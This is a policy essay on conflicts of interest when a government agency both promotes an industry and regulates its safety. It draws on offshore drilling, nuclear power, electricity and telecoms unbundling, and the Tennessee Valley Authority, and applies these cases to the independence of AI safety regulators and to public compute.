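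Democrats in Congress asked the government's auditors to investigate the merger. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office, reports that the administration also proposed to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 per cent. Given the commission's findings about money and expertise, the cut could do more harm than the merger.

In August the merged agency proposed to ease safety requirements for drilling in the Arctic. Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, notes that this was the Trump administration's second attempt. The first came when leasing and safety still belonged to separate bureaus, so the merger may not explain the proposal.

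### Japan's nuclear safety agency

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency opened in 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so an inspector's next job might be to help the companies they had just regulated. Yet Japan had joined a treaty that called for regulators to be effectively separate from promoters.

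In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power for cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent inquiry for the Diet, Japan's parliament, reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made. Since 2006 Japan's nuclear safety agency and the plant's owner, Tepco, had known that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all the plant's power. The agency knew Tepco had done nothing about this but gave the company no specific instructions.

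The inquiry called the regulators' independence from politicians, the ministries promoting nuclear power and the operators a "mockery". It also found that the regulators lacked expertise, and that Tepco worried new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The agency had learned of measures, adopted by American plants after the attacks of September 2001, that might have prevented the accident, but it didn't pass them on to Tepco. That failure is hard to attribute to the promotion of nuclear power.

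As in the United States, Japan's government chose its remedy before the main inquiry had finished. Its August 2011 plan, described in Carrigan's book, would have moved nuclear safety to an agency under the environment ministry. Opposition parties wanted a more independent agency. In June 2012, parliament passed a law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission that is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions. The law also restricted the staff's return to ministries that promote nuclear power.

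The new authority has been willing to impose large costs on the industry. No Japanese reactor ran from September 2013 to August 2015, because none had yet met the authority's new rules and the other conditions for restarting. In November 2024 it formally refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. Public anger after Fukushima presumably made this strictness easier, so the new structure may not fully explain it. The promoters have regained some influence. A 2023 law gave the industry ministry control over how long reactors may operate, and one of the authority's five members voted against the related change to its rules.

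### The Department of Energy

When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, it gave an outside regulator oversight of private power stations but left the government's own weapons plants under the agency that ran them. The Department of Energy inherited those plants. It writes their nuclear safety rules, hires contractors to run them and can fine many of those contractors for breaking the rules. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation for the department, quotes the law's description of the energy secretary as "operator and regulator of the defense nuclear facilities".

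During the Cold War, the same officials had to meet production targets for bomb material and decide whether it was safe to keep producing. A 1987 review by the National Research Council found that the Department of Energy relied almost entirely on its contractors to notice dangers, partly because its own staff knew less than the contractors did. By 1988 safety problems had shut down the last of the department's reactors for making bomb material.

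Congress responded that year with an outside advisory body rather than a split. The five-seat Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the secretary, and the department must respond publicly to its recommendations but doesn't have to follow them, Exchange Monitor reports. In 1995 an advisory committee proposed that outside regulators take over safety at the department's nuclear sites. The department tested the idea with the NRC at a few sites and dropped it in 1999.

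Even the advisory board has since become much weaker. It lost its quorum at the end of January 2025, when its chair retired, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). By late October it had one member left. According to The Spokesman-Review, federal auditors had warned that after a year without a quorum the board would be able to offer "only nonbinding advice". Its recommendations had never been binding, but they had required a public answer. Its technical staff continued to inspect sites, and before leaving, the acting head gave senior officials the power to demand reports from the department.

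Meanwhile the department has taken on a larger role in promoting industry. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to approve private test reactors under its own authority, with a target of three in operation by 4 July 2026. It also runs AI supercomputers and shares some of them with the companies that supply the chips. The board has no authority over those machines, because its remit covers only defence nuclear facilities.

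### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Inquiries follow disasters, so they can't show how often agencies promote an industry and police its safety without trouble. Carrigan tried to address this by comparing 144 American federal agencies. From 2002 to 2008 the White House budget office rated how well nearly every federal programme met its goals. Carrigan averaged these ratings for each agency and added a staff survey.

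| Kind of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 | Staff who strongly agreed they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1 per cent |
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9 per cent |
| Doesn't regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3 per cent |

Agencies with mixed missions scored about 9 points lower than the other agencies as a group, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The gap was just as large when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department. This partly supports the critics of mixed missions.

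The mixed agencies scored about the same on their regulatory programmes (49.0) as on the rest of their work (48.2). If promotion had crowded out safety, their regulatory scores should have been lower. The agencies therefore seem unfocused across all their work rather than biased against regulation, which is closer to the earlier prediction that an official with too many missions will put in less effort.

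The scores are also a poor measure of safety. They measure whether a programme met its stated goals, so an agency with modest goals could score well while accidents became more likely. The Bush administration's raters also seem to have favoured conservative agencies. A difference in political leaning as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments went with a gap of about 11 points, more than the effect of mixing missions. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, so their high average could easily depend on a few of them.

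### Carrigan's reading of the oil regulator

Carrigan doubts the most popular explanation for the failure of the Minerals Management Service, which is that its revenue collectors corrupted its inspectors. The revenue division worked mostly from Colorado and the offshore division mainly from the Gulf coast, and the two had different skills and computer systems. The offshore staff were so detached from revenue collection that they failed to pass on production data the auditors needed.

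The two divisions also competed for money. Over the 15 years to 1997, the offshore division's budget fell by 38 per cent after inflation, and its safety programme's by 24 per cent, while the revenue division grew. When a House committee summoned the service to explain its problems with revenue, the revenue division's budget grew by about $9 million a year more than the offshore division's in that year and the next, so Congress seems to have rewarded failure. The cuts to the offshore division could have weakened inspections even if inspectors never thought about royalties.

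Critics also objected that Congress let the service keep some of the rent from its leases. Carrigan points out that this rent came only from leases that weren't yet producing oil. An official who wanted to protect the income would have had a reason to delay drilling permits. Congress also capped the amount in advance, so approving one more lease wouldn't normally have earned the service more money.

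This defence doesn't extend to leasing. The offshore division's leasing staff worked closely with its safety enforcers, and Carrigan accepts that their goals could conflict. Carrigan argues that politics decided which goal took priority. From the mid-1990s presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more offshore oil. The Cato Institute adds, in a review of the book, that Congress had nearly abolished the service around then, which gave its managers good reason to please lawmakers. Carrigan doesn't claim that the service regulated well. Oil spills were at historically low levels before 2010, but a good record is weak evidence of how likely a rare catastrophe is.

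The National Commission's account is compatible with most of this. The Commission knew that a separate division collected revenue, and it described political pressure at length. But it thought the structure mattered more, because mixing the duties had made the pressure harder to resist.

### What a split can lose

Carrigan also argues that two goals can conflict while the work needed to achieve them overlaps. In the offshore division, one environmental study could help staff decide where to lease, what to charge and which safety conditions to impose. Before 1982 separate agencies had handled parts of this work, and a House committee complained of neglect, duplication and "turf wars". An agency can separate its inspectors from other staff to protect them, but this also keeps the two groups from sharing useful information.

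Suppose companies submit 100 dangerous drilling plans. A combined agency spots 90 of them because its geologists and inspectors share an office, but it wants the oil and stops only 60. A separate safety agency spots 80 and stops nine in ten of those, or 72, so the split is worthwhile. But if the two agencies barely spoke to each other and the safety agency spotted only 60, it would stop 54, and the combined agency would be safer. In this invented example, the split is worthwhile as long as the safety agency spots at least 67 plans. A legal duty to share geological data would help it do so without merging the agencies again.

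Carrigan warned of a cycle in which governments create agencies with several purposes, break them up and later create them again. The American offshore regulator has now been through the whole cycle. In 2026 the Interior Department put leasing and safety back together but kept revenue separate. Carrigan's evidence suggests that revenue staff had little effect on inspections, and a conflict between leasing and safety was much more plausible. Coordination between the two is also most useful, so there is some case for the merger. But the order mentions duplicated management and gives no example of an accident or missed danger that the separation caused.

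The record since 2010 also does not show whether the split made drilling safer. There was no spill on the same scale in American waters while the bureaus were separate, but if such a blowout happens once in 30 years on average, the chance of avoiding one for 15 years is about 60 per cent even if the reorganisation had no effect.

On balance, the cases support the critics' view that officials who promote an industry shouldn't control its safety decisions or the research behind them. The clearest example is the AEC's dependence on Shaw's division, followed closely by the Japanese agency's place in the industry ministry. The cases give much less reason to think that separating the two roles is enough. The NRC kept some of the AEC's attitudes, and the budget cuts and lobbying that weakened the Minerals Management Service could have weakened a separate safety agency too. Carrigan is right about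 those limits, but they are better arguments for giving a separate regulator money and information than for returning it to the promoters.

### How far the cases fit AI

In 1955, if the AEC refused to supply a company with nuclear fuel, the company could not lawfully get it from anyone else in the country. Outside China and the Gulf, few governments have such control over AI developers, and the largest developers don't depend on government computers. If officials regulate their own computing customers leniently, they will therefore mostly be favoring companies with smaller models.

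The oil case resembles public AI compute in that the American government owned the seabed and private companies did the drilling. But the Interior Department controlled access to all of the federal seabed, and far more money was involved. The Minerals Management Service collected an average of about $7.5 billion a year. Britain's free compute for start-ups brings in no rent, so a minister is unlikely to overlook a dangerous model to protect income from it.

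An agency that promotes an industry has a conflict of interest in policing its safety, whether or not it owns the equipment. Japan's industry ministry didn't own the Fukushima plant, but it wanted nuclear power to succeed. A business department that wants a national AI industry could put the same pressure on a safety body inside it, even if the department had no supercomputer. For most governments, separating safety decisions from the ministry for AI growth is therefore probably more urgent than separating them from the office that allocates computing time.

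Separation might also be easier in AI than it was in nuclear power. In the 1970s much of the expertise on reactor safety was in the AEC's laboratories, so Congress had to create a new research office for the NRC. Private companies hold most of the knowledge about training frontier models, so a safety body has to get that knowledge from them wherever in government the body sits. It mainly needs machine time and usage records from the state's computing centre, and an agreement between two departments could provide both.

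The exception is a government that trains very large models itself or hosts companies that do. The larger of Argonne's planned machines could make the Department of Energy an important supplier, and the department has regulated its own dangerous work for decades. Congress could create a board to oversee AI training at the national laboratories, as it did for the weapons plants. But if the board could only give advice, the department could ignore it, and a president could weaken it further by leaving its seats empty.

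## How utility and state-company rules separate seller from regulator

Governments have long owned or regulated power grids and telephone networks, and their rules for those industries separate seller from regulator more strongly than an advisory board does. The rules address two conflicts of interest. A company that runs a network may favour its own business over rivals that depend on the network. A government that owns such a company may favour it when writing or enforcing regulations. A ministry with a public supercomputer and shares in start-ups could have both conflicts.

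The remedies get stronger in five steps: separate accounts, separate staff, a separate company, separate ministers and sale of the company. Legislators chose them mainly to make competition fair, so they need some adapting to protect people from dangerous AI models.

### Separate accounts and separate staff

The mildest remedy is to make a state-owned company keep separate accounts for its public service and its commercial sales. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends this in its *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024). The government should pay openly for the public service, and no more than it costs, because the company could otherwise use the subsidy to undercut private rivals. An independent auditor should check the accounts every year.

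On a public supercomputer, separate accounts would show whether money for free research hours was paying for discounts to commercial customers. But the same manager could still sell a customer 10 million hours and then decide whether to investigate that customer.

American electricity law goes a step further, to functional separation, which keeps both activities in one organisation but gives them separate staff. In the 1990s many power companies owned both power plants and the transmission lines that competing plants needed. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) let them keep both in its Orders 888 and 889 of 1996, but barred their power traders from getting special help from the colleagues who ran the lines. The traders had to use the lines on the same published terms as outsiders and learn about spare capacity from the same public website. A revision in the Federal Register (1997)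 required companies to offer any discount on that website, post the details immediately and give other customers the same discount on comparable routes.

Some customers thought requiring separate staff was far too weak. American Forest & Paper, a trade group, objected to relying on "a monopolist's code of conduct". FERC replied that nobody had shown that separate staff wouldn't work, and that splitting up the companies could cost more.

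Three years later, FERC was less confident. In Order 2000, it reported serious concerns about separation or improper information sharing at four or more companies, and its staff had confirmed other breaches. Complainants cited a company that quickly confirmed an affiliate's requests to use its lines while independent traders waited much longer. FERC suspected that many breaches would never come to light. It encouraged companies to hand control of their lines to independent regional operators, but didn't require them to.

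In *Whither Order No. 888?* (2005), Moot, a lawyer who became FERC's general counsel, found the evidence of favouritism thin and pointed out that nobody had measured how often it happened. Independent companies had added about 160,000 megawatts of generating capacity since 1997, though that figure probably included plants they had bought from the old monopolies. FERC's audits had found mistakes but no widespread discrimination. Moot suspected that unclear rules caused much of the trouble. Most disputes arose when the lines were full, and FERC had said little about how companies should measure or share scarce capacity. Heavier fines can't deter violations if companies can't tell what the rules require.

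After a court struck down part of a stricter set of conduct rules, which separated whole companies within a group, FERC (2008) proposed to go back to separating employees by the work they did. It wrote that this approach had worked well for many years.

At a computing centre, functional separation would give the staff who check customers' computing jobs their own manager and no sales target. That manager and the sales manager would still report to the same chief executive, who might want to keep a big customer.

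### A separate company

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/944* (2019) lets some power companies keep their transmission lines if an independent company operates them. The operator decides who can use the lines and what to build. The owner pays for projects that the national regulator has approved, or lets someone else pay. The European Commission must approve the operator's appointment, and the regulator then monitors both companies.

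An independent operator takes daily decisions away from the owner, but the owner can still delay investment. A grid owner that also owns power plants has little reason to hurry to build a transmission line that would help a competitor. Similarly, a ministry that owned a supercomputer and let an independent company allocate computing time could delay buying chips if it disliked the company's choices.

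FiberCop, an Italian network company, describes a weaker form of separation used in telecoms. The network becomes a separate legal entity with its own accounts and directors, but the same parent company still owns it and receives its profits.

### Separate ministers

None of these steps moves the regulator away from the seller. European law began to do that in a dispute over cheap telephones. Belgium's state telephone company, RTT, sold telephones and also decided which other telephones people could connect to its network. The Advocate General's opinion, published on lagen.nu, quotes the Belgian rule, which allowed only equipment supplied or approved by RTT on its lines. When the retailer GB-Inno-BM started selling unapproved telephones at very low prices, RTT asked a court to stop it.

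In December 1991 the European Court of Justice ruled that a government could not let a company that sold telephones set the standards for its rivals' telephones and check whether those telephones complied. The company, RTT, argued that nobody had shown it treating a rival unfairly. The Court didn't require such evidence, because the arrangement itself gave RTT an obvious advantage.

The European Court of Justice had accepted the same principle nine months earlier in *Case C-202/88*, in which France, supported by Italy, Belgium, Germany and Greece, challenged *Commission Directive 88/301/EEC* (1988). The directive required governments to have telephone equipment approved by a body independent of the companies selling it. The Times reported in *The European Commission tries to disengage national monopolies* (1989) that France objected to the legal power the European Commission had used. The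 Court struck out parts of the directive but kept the rule on independent approval. In *Procureur du Roi v Lagauche and others* (1993), it added that a public body could approve radio equipment as long as it didn't supply that equipment itself.

A national computing centre that decided which private data centres were safe enough to train frontier models would be in RTT's position. The Court's approach would suit AI well, because outsiders can rarely prove that a safety decision was biased but can easily find out whether the body that made it also sells compute.

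Article 6 of the European Electronic Communications Code, *Independence of national regulatory and other competent authorities*, requires a government that keeps ownership or control of a telecoms company to ensure "effective structural separation" between owning it and regulating the industry. In Germany, for instance, the finance ministry manages the government's shares in Deutsche Telekom, while other ministries oversee the telecoms regulator. The European Commission can take a government that breaks the rule to the EU's Court of Justice.

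The Code binds national governments and covers telecoms, so it doesn't apply to the Commission's role in AI as both a funder of supercomputers and a regulator.

Electricity law is more permissive. Under the EU rules on *Unbundling of Transmission System Operators*, one person normally can't control both a transmission grid and a company that generates or sells power. A government may still own both if separate public bodies control them, because the law then treats those bodies as different people. The national regulator must certify the grid operator after receiving the European Commission's opinion.

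In 2010, the Commission said in guidance on an earlier version of the rule that the two bodies had to be truly separate and free from the common influence of a third public body. Read strictly, this would rule out any two ministries, since both answer to the same prime minister. Regulators have been more lenient in practice, accepting Denmark's arrangement, in which the energy ministry owned the grid and the finance ministry held most of the shares in the country's largest power company. The test therefore seems to depend more on who manages each company than on whether someone could overrule both managers.

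The OECD guidelines recommend a wider separation than either law requires, though they aren't binding. The OECD calls a government that makes policy, regulates a market and owns a company in it "both a major market player and an arbitrator". The guidelines recommend giving each job to a different part of government. They also recommend separating the state's shareholdings from any department that is a client or main supplier of the company. Britain's Cabinet Office would have trouble following that advice because it promotes public-sector AI and is involved with the Sovereign AI fund. The guidelines also advise against putting politicians who can influence a company's operating conditions on its board, but Saudi Arabia's prime minister chairs Humain.

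### Selling the business

A sale removes the government's interest in the company's profits. The European Union's *Directive 2009/72/EC* (2009) cites the European Parliament's view that separate ownership was the most effective way to encourage investment in grids and give newcomers fair access. The power company E.ON ended its conflict of interest between running the lines and generating power by selling its German transmission grid in 2010. The buyer, TenneT, belonged to the Dutch state. If a government sold its supercomputers, the highest bidder might likewise be another government's investment fund.

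A government that has sold its computers may still buy AI and promote the industry, which would give it other reasons to dislike a strict safety decision. It could also recreate the original conflict of interest by buying shares in an AI developer. In telecoms, FiberCop's strongest remedy includes a ban on the separated companies re-entering each other's markets. A government could pass a similar law against holding such shares, but a later government could repeal it.

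The new owner would also need regulating from the first day. *Recommendations for Reducing Costs and Improving Reliability for Tennessee Valley Authority Customers* (2025), from the American renewable energy group ACORE, advises that before Congress decides whether to sell the federal power company's transmission lines, it should examine the rules and incentives a private owner would face.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

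The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a company owned entirely by the federal government, regulates its own prices but not its own reactors. Its nine directors, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, set its power rates, according to TVA (2024). In most of Europe, an independent regulator fixes or approves what a grid can charge, according to EUR-Lex's *Internal market for electricity*.

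In a 1982 report, Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), described TVA's board as uniquely autonomous compared with other utilities or federal bodies. GAO's *Tennessee Valley Authority* (1995) reported that TVA was $26 billion in debt and had spent $14 billion on nuclear plants that produced no power and whose cost it hadn't yet included in its rates. An outside regulator might have questioned this spending earlier, though private utilities with outside regulators also wasted billions on unfinished reactors.

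Congress could have put TVA's rates under FERC. LegiStorm's *Oversight Responsibility for Tennessee Valley Authority*, a summary of the auditors' work, says this would have opened the rates to outside scrutiny but would have conflicted with the board's legal responsibility for them. ACORE was still asking for the change in 2025.

AI has made the board's pricing decisions more important. *Data center power sales drive $220M increase in TVA's net income* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that TVA earned $965 million in the first nine months of its financial year. *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (Myers, 2026) describes how TVA, which sets its own prices, then created a separate class of rates for large customers such as data centres and avoided raising household bills.

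TVA has much less freedom over nuclear safety, because it needs licences from the NRC, the nuclear regulator. In 1985 it shut down all five of its working reactors over safety problems. *Time for the Sun to Set on the Tennessee Valley Authority*, a critical paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, credits the NRC with forcing the shutdown. TVA took the reactors out of service itself, but it couldn't restart them until the NRC was satisfied. The first came back in 1988 and the last in 2007.

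The NRC's power to license TVA's reactors is much stronger than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's power to advise the Energy Department. One federal agency usually can't sue another, but the NRC doesn't need a court to stop TVA, because TVA may not build or run a reactor without the NRC's permission. In September 2026, TVA got the country's first construction permit for a small modular reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee (Rowe, 2026, *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*).

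For public compute, the TVA model would let a state company set its own prices but require an outside regulator's permission for any training run above a certain size. If the regulator and the company disagreed, the run would wait. The regulator would need enough staff to decide quickly, because slow decisions would also delay safe runs.

### An invented national compute company

Suppose a government sets up a company with 20,000 chips that work 80 per cent of the time, or about 140 million chip-hours a year. The company gives half of those hours to researchers and sells the rest at £2 each, for £140 million a year. It competes with private clouds, and its customers include start-ups in which the government owns shares, as well as their private competitors.

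The government wants competitive neutrality, the principle that a state-owned supplier gets no advantage over private rivals from being state-owned. The OECD guidelines would cover the company's commercial sales but probably not its free hours, because they generally exclude non-profit work in the public interest, including work for which users pay only what it costs. Some of the real machines described earlier could therefore fall outside the guidelines, perhaps including the paid half of Lux, if AMD does buy its time at cost.

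Under a published-price rule, the company would post its prices and every discount on a public website. If it offered a state-backed start-up 50p off each of 10 million hours, the discount would cost £5 million. If it had to offer the same terms on all 70 million hours it sells, the cost would rise to £35 million, which would discourage favours. As in the American rule, it could limit the offer to comparable time, such as nights or older chips. The company would be less able to attract a large customer with a private deal, as commercial clouds routinely do.

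*Equal access.* A published price doesn't help a customer who can't get any chips. Suppose 4,000 chips are available, and a state-backed start-up and its competitor each want 3,000 for six weeks. If the first complete application wins, an auditor can check the decision by comparing two timestamps, whereas a rule favouring projects of strategic importance would let the company defend almost any choice. Moot's diagnosis of the American grid applies here, because compute is often scarce and officials like to keep their discretion. The company could still reserve hours for safety testers or urgent national work if it announced the reserve in advance.

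The people who run the machines will know which companies are training large models, when they start and how much they spend. A state-backed competitor would benefit from this information. EU electricity law addresses a similar risk by barring a grid operator that used to belong to a power company from passing commercially sensitive information or staff to businesses that generate or sell power. The compute company could adopt the same ban on passing information or staff to start-ups in the government's portfolio and to the officials who manage the government's shares.

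Keeping secrets from the regulator is harder, because the regulator needs to know about dangerous runs. The company could report what every private cloud must report, such as who the customer is, how many chips it used and whether the job matched its description. It would withhold code, contracts and business plans unless the regulator formally demanded them. An engineer who saw signs of serious danger could report them immediately, and an auditor could later check that the report contained no commercial secrets.

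Without such a barrier, customers might tell the company less. FERC cited a warning from the body responsible for the grid's reliability that power companies were reluctant to share operating data with grid owners because they suspected the owners of passing it to their own traders. That reluctance could make the grid less reliable. Similarly, a start-up that expected its plans to reach a competitor might describe its training run as vaguely as possible, which would make a dangerous run harder to spot.

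The OECD guidelines oppose exempting state companies from laws or their enforcement. The compute company would therefore identify its customers, keep usage records and report incidents as private clouds do, and face the same penalties. Neutrality also limits how much stricter the government can be with its own company, since customers who dislike extra checks can take their work elsewhere. If the government wants the company to test more thoroughly than the law requires, it could treat this as a public service and pay for it separately. Managers would then have less reason to cut the extra tests when sales were poor.

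Neutrality doesn't determine how strict the common rules should be. If private clouds don't have to report suspicious runs, a perfectly neutral government wouldn't require its own company to report them either.

Another condition could come from American open-access law. Publicly owned utilities were mostly outside FERC's direct control, but to use a private company's lines under the open-access terms, they had to offer that company comparable access to their own. Similarly, private clouds could agree to share the names of customers they had refused on safety grounds only if the government's compute company did the same. If both sides shared names, a refused customer would find it harder to split a job among several suppliers.

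### What each step would cost

These estimates assume that an extra employee costs about £100,000 a year, including overheads.

| Step | Extra cost a year | What the money pays for | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | £1 million | Accountants and an outside audit | Arguments over how to divide shared costs |
| Separate staff | £2 million | A checking team of about 15, with its own computer systems | Sales staff and checkers share less knowledge |
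| Separate company | £5 million | Its own board, lawyers and administration | Owner and operator have to negotiate new investment |
| Separate ministers | £1 million | A small team in the second ministry | Slower decisions, and disputes that go to the prime minister |
| Sale | £140 million | Buying back the researchers' 70 million hours at £2 each | The government can no longer set safety conditions as the owner |

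The sale price and the savings on running the machines would offset some or all of the last figure. Separate staff might cost more than this in practice. FirstEnergy, an American power company, told FERC that it had doubled some of its grid staff to handle the wholesale customers who made up 5 per cent of its transmission business, and was still struggling to keep up.

Halting the risky training run in the earlier example was worth £10 million, net of the cost of stopping it. The separate checking team would therefore pay for itself if it led to one extra halt like that every five years. Separate ministers would need to lead to only one every ten years, but the separate company would need to lead to one every two years. That seems unlikely, because the company's main benefit is fairer treatment of competitors.

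A government doesn't have to take the steps in order. It could leave the supercomputer inside a ministry, with separate checking staff, and put the safety regulator under a different minister. In this example, that would cost £3 million a year and deal with the conflict that matters most for safety. A government that also wanted private clouds to compete with its machines on fair terms would have a better reason to pay for a separate company.

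### Two bodies under one cabinet

Two ministers in one cabinet may be separate only on paper, since a prime minister who has promised voters a national AI champion can influence both. The electricity rule does little to prevent this, because it only declares that two public bodies are "deemed not to be the same person".

Even so, formal separations have had some effect. The American orders left traders and grid staff in the same company under the same chief executive, yet independent power plants still multiplied. European telecoms regulators with stronger formal protections also seem to have favoured state companies less, though the evidence described earlier was mixed. TVA's reactors stayed shut for years, even though the president appoints both TVA's directors and the NRC's commissioners. That history may be less reassuring now, because President Trump dismissed members of both bodies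 in 2025.

The European rules also had enforcers outside the national cabinet. Belgium's government could not overrule the Court of Justice when a retailer challenged RTT's powers, and the Commission could sue governments that kept regulation and ownership together. Britain's AI testers and public computers are in departments that share a minister, and no outside body certifies that the two are separate. A British government that wanted such a check could ask Parliament's auditors to review the arrangement and publish their findings.

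Competitors can provide another check. FERC learned about much of the favouritism on the American grid from rival power traders, who lost money because of it. The OECD guidelines would let a state company's competitors take their complaints to an unbiased court or tribunal. A private cloud company that spends heavily on checking its customers would have good reason to complain if the public company skipped the same checks. But it would have no reason to complain about a rule that was too weak but applied to everyone equally, and it couldn't see what was running on the public company's machines. In countries where the state owns most of the large data centres, there may be no private rival to complain.

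## What independence an AI safety regulator would need

When no private rival can complain, a regulator has to find problems on the government's machines by itself. It will struggle to do this if the officials responsible for those machines can dismiss its head, cut its budget or refuse it entry. Governments agreed on general wording for a similar problem in the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety.

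Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each country to give its nuclear regulator "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". Each country must also ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body concerned with the "promotion or utilization" of nuclear energy. This is a good model for AI because "utilization" would cover agencies that run the machines or buy the models, and "promotion" would cover business ministries. An AI version could require a government to separate its safety regulator's functions from those of any body that promotes, supplies, owns or uses AI.

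An AI law that requires "effective separation" between the regulator and the agencies promoting AI would have to spell out what that means. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires the same of nuclear regulators, and Japan had already joined it when it put its nuclear safety agency inside the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Member countries review each other's safety reports, but no court can make one of them reorganise its government.

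### Seven conditions and the conflicts they address

*Appointment and dismissal.* A minister who can replace the regulator's head at will can get around most other protections. Britain already has a stronger model in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees state surveillance. The commissioner serves a fixed term, and the prime minister normally can't end it early unless both Houses of Parliament agree.

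The law should also stop one person from holding conflicting jobs. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked Leung for building up the Institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. Leung then became the Institute's vice-chair and an adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, whose purposes include growth. Nothing suggests that these overlapping roles affected the Institute's tests, but a regulator with legal powers shouldn't share its leaders with bodies that promote AI.

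Private jobs can cause the same problem. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter to Narayan about Matt Clifford, who took a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal. Recusal would work badly at a frontier AI regulator, because a chair with ties to one big developer would have to step aside from a large share of the important cases.

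If the regulator's budget included 1 per cent of a national compute company's sales, closing the account of a customer that spent £40 million a year would cost the regulator £400,000 a year, enough to employ about four inspectors. Parliament could avoid this by setting the budget for several years at a time and taking none of it from compute sales or dividends.

The regulator also needs guaranteed computing time for testing, so that a supplier can't reduce it after an unwelcome report. Some of that time should be on machines that the supplier doesn't run. Otherwise, a regulator investigating a public supercomputer would have to run its tests on that supercomputer, where the operator could see what the regulator was working on.

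An AI safety regulator would need the right to publish its findings, because ministers with shares or a contract to protect will find it harder to ignore a warning that voters have read. The Institute's directors can address the government publicly, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, but they have no obvious legal right to publish a test result that ministers want to keep secret. A law could let the regulator publish a summary of every test, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The regulator would have to note in the summary any further cuts that a minister ordered.

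An evaluator with the legal power to demand access does not need to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, but the Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can be used against them. Inspectors could then miss weaknesses that engineers know about but the inspectors might not think to ask about. The law could reduce this loss by giving companies some time to fix flaws they report voluntarily before any penalty applies.

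The regulator would need power over the government's own machines and models to deal directly with the government's conflicts of interest as a supplier and as a customer. The licence that the Tennessee Valley Authority needs for its reactors is a good model for very large runs on public supercomputers. According to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*, an Irish parliamentary committee wants the country's National AI Office to be independent enough to avoid conflicts with the state's own use and design of AI.

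Courts can correct a regulator that is unfair to a company, because a company that is refused approval will sue. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) advises American legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, since a licensing system may give the developer a constitutional right to fair procedure. But courts are much less useful when a regulator is too lenient, because nobody may have the right to sue over an approval, and American courts seldom review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule.

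Legislators therefore have to watch for leniency themselves, and to do that they need a regulator that answers their questions. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the Institute took almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting, then proposed a date when members were away. The Institute did give evidence in October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

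### How existing bodies measure up

| Condition | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | European AI Office | California under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Cabinet Office, with AI strategy and adoption | Commerce Department | European Commission | Several offices |
| Appointment | Government chooses its leaders | Administration chooses; no confirmed director in July 2026 | Commission chooses | Voters elect the attorney general; the governor appoints the emergency services director |
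| Budget | Ministers propose, Parliament approves | Congress, through the Commerce Department | EU budget, through the Commission | Governor and legislature |
| Compute for testing | Guaranteed, but amount secret | No known guarantee | No known guarantee | No testing role |
| Publication | Publishes, without a known legal right | Administration reportedly told it to stop | Commission decides, within confidentiality rules | Yearly anonymous summary of incidents |
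| Power to compel access | None | None | Can demand information and test models | Developers must report, but no power to test |
| Power over government AI | None | None | Covers public developers, but not systems used only for defence or national security | None evident |
| Review | Parliament | Congress | EU courts and Parliament | State courts and legislature |

The two national testing bodies meet very few of the conditions. The Institute still shares a department with the officials who promote AI in the public sector, according to the Cabinet Office. The Atlantic Council considers the American center underfunded, and the center has no authority to restrict a model.

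The European AI Office has by far the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a general-purpose model and order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Office is legally part of the Commission, so it has no separate head with legal protection from dismissal. The Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but has no equivalent rule separating the Office from the Commission staff who fund supercomputers.

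California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates frontier developers and provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. It gives these tasks to different offices. Developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A consortium within the Government Operations Agency would plan CalCompute once the legislature funded it. The attorney general is elected separately from the governor, so a governor who had promised a successful cluster couldn't dismiss the official enforcing the law.

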